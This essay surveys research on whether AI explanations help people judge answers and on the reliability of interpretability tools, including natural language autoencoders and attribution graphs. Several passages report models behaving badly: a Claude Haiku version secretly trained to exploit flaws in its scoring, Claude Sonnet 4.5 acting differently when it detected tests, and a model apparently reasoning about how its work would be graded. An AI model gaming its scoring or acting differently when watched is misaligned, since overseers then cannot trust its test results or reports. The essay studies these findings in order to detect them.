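The chain of thought seems to have been most useful for judging answers when people didn't find it helpful. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of answers, and 56 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 36 per cent of answers, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. This may be because R1 writes more confused reasoning when its answer is wrong, so a reader who gives up on the reasoning and rejects the answer would often be right.

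The arguments on both sides may have worked even less directly. V3 had to argue against every answer, including the right ones. In one problem, R1 correctly calculated that an integral equals π²/4 − 2. V3 argued against this answer by listing mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, with no evidence that R1 had made any of them. Arguments like these can't show people where an error is, though they might encourage them to look for one.

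Explanations may also help some people more than others. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 47 per cent of the answers correctly without an explanation and 59 per cent with the chain of thought. When they said they already knew the answer, they judged 80 per cent correctly without an explanation and 64 per cent with one. There were few such cases, so the apparent harm may not be real.

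### Noticing a faulty step

A mistake in an explanation can lower people's trust only if they notice it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other cases, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

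| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed most of the contradictions and invented details, but they overlooked about 60 per cent of the missing steps. They would probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to look.

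The results give the fifth premise some support, since people trusted the system less when its reasoning was faulty, though this depended on their noticing the fault. Among people who saw faulty reasoning, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost as high as the rating for sound reasoning.

Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues collected ordinary reasoning from six models, ahead of contradictions and invented details. Some readers may have thought that a missing step was too obvious to mention. But if people often miss a gap in an argument, they are even less likely to spot unfaithful reasoning when the argument is complete. A chain of thought can omit the hint that led to the answer, for example, and still give a complete argument.

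A confident tone made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors 50.4 per cent of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5 per cent of the time when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Their trust in the system hardly changed. These percentages appear to include people who saw sound reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there.

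Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more and report fewer errors. They suggest that people often judge reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. That is plausible, especially for moral questions, which may have no answer a reader can check. But we can't tell from a correlation whether agreeing with the verdict made people less careful or noticing an error made them disagree.

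Checking the reasoning with a second model would help only partly. When the researchers gave six models the same task, the models found 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions but only 30 to 68 per cent of the missing steps. When a prompt specifically asked about missing steps, the models found 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

### Sources and contradictions

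Explanations are more useful when they give people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers, some right and some wrong, from an imaginary model called Theta. The answers came with supporting details, links to sources, both, or neither.

Supporting details made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though this increase was smaller than the one from details. The fifth premise predicts this pattern for explanations, but links help people check the answer itself, not how the model reached it, and only if the source exists and is accurate.

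The finding about supporting details agrees with a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite. In that experiment, explanations from earlier kinds of AI system made people agree with the systems' recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right. The chain of thought didn't have this effect in Palod and colleagues' own experiment. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but the type of text may matter too. Supporting details normally present only one side, whereas R1's chain of thought for the integral contained repeated checks of whether a step was valid.

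Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when details in the explanation contradicted each other. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not inserted them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result fits the finding that people notice most contradictions in reasoning.

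Even when people become more suspicious of a model, they may not change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that divides a model's answer into claims, marks the ones that the source papers don't support, and shows what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text that a model had written about scientific papers. They trusted the model significantly less than when they had ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text significantly more.

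The researchers were short of time, and the extra information cluttered the screen. Checking every claim was tiring, and keeping the model's text was easier. The tool reduced trust but not reliance. A busy doctor could respond the same way to a warning about a diagnosis.

### Explanations drawn from the computation

Language models wrote the explanations in these experiments. No participant saw an attribution graph or a readout from the Jacobian lens, so the results don't directly test the fifth premise, which is about correct accounts of a model's computation.

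Another part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to a test. They had models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how much probability the model had assigned to its answer. People rated the answers, and the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the probability, to estimate what would happen if a chatbot always expressed as much confidence as its probabilities justified.

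People's confidence then matched the models' accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the model's help, they did no better than before.

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can do better to keep a model's answer even when it is probably wrong. Suppose a question has four options and the model's answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60 per cent, so switching to one of them at random gives a 20 per cent chance of being right. In the experiments with multiple-choice questions, participants kept the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 39 per cent of the time if they had kept it.

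Judging more accurately which answers to trust therefore helps people only if they have a good alternative to the ones they doubt. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test, and a lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up. The participants had no such option, so the experiment probably understates how useful such information would be at work.

The evidence for the fifth premise's two claims is uneven. Explanations seem to make people accept more right answers, but they are much less reliable at making people reject wrong ones. The clearest successes with wrong answers came from links to sources and from contradictions that people could see. Arguments on both sides may also help, but the evidence is weak. The premise is false as a general claim about explanations, because some increase trust in right and wrong answers alike.

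Explanations drawn from a model's computation could still help people judge answers, because they can reveal a reason for doubt that isn't in the text. For example, the trace of Claude's reply about Andrej Karpathy suggested that it had recognised his name without knowing the answer. A user who learned this would have a specific reason to look up the paper Claude named. But the user would have to understand the explanation, believe it and bother to check, and the experiments with written explanations suggest that many people would not.

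A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers would show three groups of doctors the same set of diagnoses, some of them wrong. One group would see only the diagnoses, another would also see a plain summary of the trace for each one, and the third would see convincing summaries that didn't match the model's computation. If the premise is right, the doctors with the real summaries should accept more of the right diagnoses and fewer of the wrong ones than either of the other groups. Without the group given false summaries, any improvement might come from having something persuasive to read.

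## How far the explanations can be trusted

An experiment with doctors would need correct traces of the diagnoses. The fourth premise of the argument is that researchers can obtain these traces. Researchers can currently do this for some outputs but not for most, and they also need ways to tell a correct account from one that only sounds right.

### What a good explanation has to do

A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do in new cases. Changing the activations it refers to should change the output in the way it implies. The explanation should also do better than simpler alternatives, such as a guess based only on what the model wrote.

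In their survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues turn similar requirements into measurements. For prediction, they compare how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanation. If people are right 70 per cent of the time without it and 72 per cent with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 2 percentage points, regardless of how enlightening it feels.

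For interventions, they use two scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the named parts switched off / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the named parts working / normal performance

Testing only whether an explanation is necessary, or only whether it is sufficient, can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions about state capitals correctly, and researchers think it does so by first working out the state. When they switch off that route, the model still gets 81 per cent right. It has lost a tenth of its accuracy, so the necessity is 0.1. When they keep that route and switch off everything else, it gets 72 per cent right, which is four-fifths of its original accuracy, so the sufficiency is 0.8. The route alone is enough for most of the correct answers, but the model barely needs it, presumably because it can use a shortcut instead.

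### What attribution graphs miss

The explanation of "Austin" held up when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, but they got useful explanations for only about a quarter of their prompts. If the same rate held for medical questions, a doctor with 100 diagnoses would get useful explanations for about 25 of them and couldn't choose which.

Partial coverage also weakens any claim that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports finding no mechanism for deception. Such a mechanism could still be in the other 70 per cent. They recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined, for instance the 10 per cent of connections with the largest effects.

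The graphs also describe a stand-in for the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers judge the stand-in by whether its outputs match the original's. Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a good match doesn't prove that the readable parts of the stand-in correspond to anything in the model. Testing the graph on the original model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A wrong explanation would tend to predict effects that don't appear, but the features researchers manipulate in these tests still come from the stand-in.

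A more complete method would also have to explain what determines where the model's attention goes, which the graphs leave out. The present method already takes a lot of computation. According to Barez and colleagues, training this kind of stand-in for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time.

### Translating activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs much less interpretation by hand. It uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. An autoencoder is a network that compresses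 something and then restores it, and here the compressed version is English text.

Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the vector accurately. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average of all the vectors. Ignoring the text and always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of what guessing the average would produce.

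Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable or true. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and guessed what a model would be thinking about where each one stopped. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training, with a penalty if the verbaliser drifted too far from its initial style, raised the score to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

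The result is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but it covers only one layer and one position at a time. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing every position in a long conversation is impractical.

### English questions, Russian answers

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to people who had written in English. In one conversation it switched to Russian. The user's mention of vodka does not seem to have caused the switch, because the descriptions of Claude's activations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

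Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each involving a different language. Well before Claude switched, the descriptions named the language it would switch to and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

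This is good evidence that the descriptions can be useful, because the training data provided an independent check. It is less clear that the researchers needed them. For *Would this change your answer?*, researchers described the behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 listed the faulty data first in 9 out of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5 listed it first in 3 and among its first three guesses in 6. The researchers knew the answer when they described the behaviour, which may have made guessing easier, but an explanation that takes more effort to produce should still be better than a guess.

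### Predicting the effect of a change

The main experiment in *Would this change your answer?* tested several tools on a much larger set of behaviours. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the mistakes.

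The researchers collected many such edits, only some of which changed a model's behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones did. It always had the original conversation. In some runs, it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a list of active features, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

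The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not how the two were connected. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Knowing that a model is representing both "max" and a range doesn't tell us that the first led to a mistake about the second.

The experiment didn't test attribution graphs, which are designed to show such connections, and it didn't let the predictor change any activations. It also covered only behaviours that someone could explain by editing the prompt, so their causes were already visible. Tools that read activations may help more when the cause is hidden. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Agents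 with the autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, while agents with earlier tools had not done so reliably. However, deliberately training a fault into a model may leave unusually obvious traces, so naturally occurring faults could be harder to find.

### False claims in the descriptions

The autoencoder's descriptions, which some people hope will expose hallucinations, often contain plainly false claims themselves. For example, one described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of annals that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such claims confabulations.

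Broad claims are more reliable than specific ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about names and 24 per cent of claims about other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

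These percentages cover only claims about the text, which a reader can check against it. Claims about what the model is doing need a different test. At the end of the line about a man grabbing a carrot, the autoencoder's description suggested that Claude was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to suggest "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activations. Claude stopped using "rabbit", but it produced the intended rhyme only about half the time.

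Such tests can't settle some of the most important claims. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes suggested that Claude knew it was being tested when it hadn't said so. They did so less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as we would expect if Claude had been suspicious. Šekrst and Geld reply that activations representing artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way whether or not Claude believed it was being tested. The advice to confirm descriptions by other means is therefore hardest to follow when people most need the tool, such as when looking for hidden aims.

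### How a false description can score well

Another group of researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used at the start. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model with about 7 billion weights. They started one from ordinary summaries by Claude and the other from false summaries they had told Claude to write. For a passage advertising a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

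| Starting summaries | Score before main training | Final score | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text. The version that started from falsehoods eventually rebuilt the activations almost as well as the ordinary version, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Training also made the ordinary version less accurate while its score rose.

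Most of the reconstruction accuracy may have come from a few true details. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and this quotation is especially useful for rebuilding the vector at that position. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67.

The false claims may also have worked as a code. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "Ohio" when the model represents Texas, and the reconstructor learns to turn "Ohio" back into the vector for Texas. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was always wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which lowered the scores only slightly. That makes a code hidden in the wording unlikely, but the test would miss the "Ohio" code, because a paraphrase or translation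 would still refer to Ohio.

Šekrst and Geld describe the general problem as a difference between identifying an activation and explaining what it does. For example, a description might say that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the vector, so the second could be false without lowering the score, which doesn't depend on what the model does next. Researchers could test the second part with an intervention, by changing the activation and seeing whether the news became blunter.

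The figures from the small model may not carry over to larger ones. Qwen2.5-7B is fairly old, and the researchers trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for the same model. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Even the researchers' ordinary version was far less accurate than the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. But this comparison also supports the main point that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean more accurate explanations, since the Opus autoencoder made many more true claims with a lower reconstruction score, 0.61. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users still judge these tools mainly by reconstruction.

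Researchers have begun to change what the training rewards. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage that used a second model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones, which made the descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, as one might expect when false claims are penalised. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one, and found that this curbed the growth of false claims.

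Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training doesn't always make the descriptions more useful to people. All their measures improved early on, but the descriptions later became less informative about how Qwen solved maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. The descriptions did sometimes contain information that Qwen couldn't report itself. For example, Qwen was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. So a description can contain real information about a model even when its individual sentences are unreliable.

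### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without allowing for how many would pass by chance. If 1,000 places each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, we should expect about 50.

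*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced BERT's weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance even though the network had learned nothing.

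The probe can work even on a random network because the network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, and the probe can learn which kind of vector goes with which kind of review. Its success shows that the activations contain information about the review, but not that the network has learned to recognise opinions or uses that information.

The paper lists similar results for other methods. Researchers have found apparently meaningful features in untrained language models, and some methods that use interventions have produced explanations of random networks.

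The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a comparison that could prove it wrong. The simplest comparison is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time on the trained network and 77 per cent on the random copies, training can account for only 3 percentage points of that accuracy. Twenty random copies can be enough for a basic test, because if there were no real difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of them, or just under 5 per cent.

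Researchers can also randomise a single layer, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, depending on which alternative they want to rule out. Several of these checks need little computation because they don't require retraining the model.

The criticism affects some findings more than others. An untrained network couldn't name the capital of Texas, let alone pass the swapped-state test, so the Dallas result is unlikely to be a false positive like the dead salmon. The label on a single feature is more vulnerable if the only evidence for it is a list of passages that seem to have something in common.

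### When several explanations fit

Several incompatible explanations may fit all the evidence about a trained network equally well. The paper treats this problem as more fundamental than the one raised by random networks, though they are a useful warning.

Sometimes this happens because the evidence is too thin, but it can also happen because the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. In a room with two lamps, each bright enough to read by, someone who unplugs the left lamp can still read and might conclude that only the right one matters. Someone who unplugs the right lamp could conclude the opposite. Repeating either test wouldn't help, but unplugging both lamps and then trying each one alone would show that either is enough.

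Switching off one part of a network sometimes has no visible effect because other parts compensate. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which parts to switch off together to reveal the effect. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one, because several may be equally simple. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method happened to find.

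Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an explanation in 2023 of the method the networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them. These networks were tiny compared with Claude, and the researchers had studied them very carefully.

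Competing explanations of a model matter for trust only when they make different predictions about cases someone cares about. A hospital can use either of two accounts of a diagnostic model if they agree about every patient it is likely to see. But if they disagree about pregnant patients, for example, a doctor needs to know that both are still possible, and a report that gives only one would create false confidence.

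### Whether fuller explanations are feasible

Researchers disagree about whether better methods will overcome these problems. In a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that language models are probably too complex to explain in terms of their small parts, because an account short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of what a very large model does. They recommended working from the top down instead, by finding and controlling broad patterns in the activations.

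Their argument is strong against explaining a whole model, but weaker against explaining particular outputs. The account of how Claude got from Dallas to Austin leaves out nearly all of Claude, but it correctly predicted the result of the swap.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also lowered his expectations. In 2025 he said that the most ambitious version of the field's goal was probably dead, though he still thought the research was worthwhile. His team had already moved away from one popular way of extracting features after it did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. Later that year, the team announced that it was turning to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe this as choosing tasks on which researchers can measure progress with today's models, and using whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model.

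Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, which made its safety tests harder to interpret. Researchers reduced its awareness of being tested by suppressing a direction in its activations, so they could see how it behaved when it was less aware. They didn't need a full explanation of how Claude recognised tests to do this.

Others think it is a mistake to settle for partial understanding. Leo Gao argued in 2025 that only a much fuller understanding could rule out hidden faults in future models. He acknowledged that current tools fall far short, and proposed starting with fairly loose standards for explanations and tightening them as methods improve. The two sides agree about much of the evidence, and differ mainly over how much understanding safety requires and whether the tools will improve quickly enough to provide it.

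Automation is the main reason to think they might. Language models can already do some of the slow work of explanation. One model reads passages that activate a feature and proposes a label, and a second uses the label to predict when the feature will be active in new passages. If the predictions are poor, the first model tries again. More recent systems choose their own tools and run interventions without human help.

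This could greatly increase coverage, but could also repeat the same mistake across millions of features. Barez and colleagues suggest people check a random sample of the results, such as 5 per cent. For a million features, that would be 50,000 explanations. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Automated labeling doesn't fully answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection either, because no one could read a million labels, even if they were all correct. An AI system could search the labels and give a short answer to a particular question, but people would then have to trust that system. It would help if the system also named an intervention and predicted its effect, since anyone with access to the model could test the prediction.

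The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Barez and colleagues describe six approaches to interpretability and conclude that none is best for every purpose. The most thorough explanations still come mainly from small models in controlled settings. Barez and colleagues also report that tools for reading activations have not clearly helped AI investigators more than behavioural testing has. They think developers should generally be free to release models that meet practical safety standards, even if those models have not been fully explained, except in areas such as those with very high stakes.

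Developers already use explanations they know are unreliable. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used natural language autoencoders while training Claude Opus 4.8, and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how its work would be graded, though neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. An investigator who treats such an explanation as a lead mostly loses time if it is false, but a doctor who relied on a false one when choosing a treatment could harm a patient.
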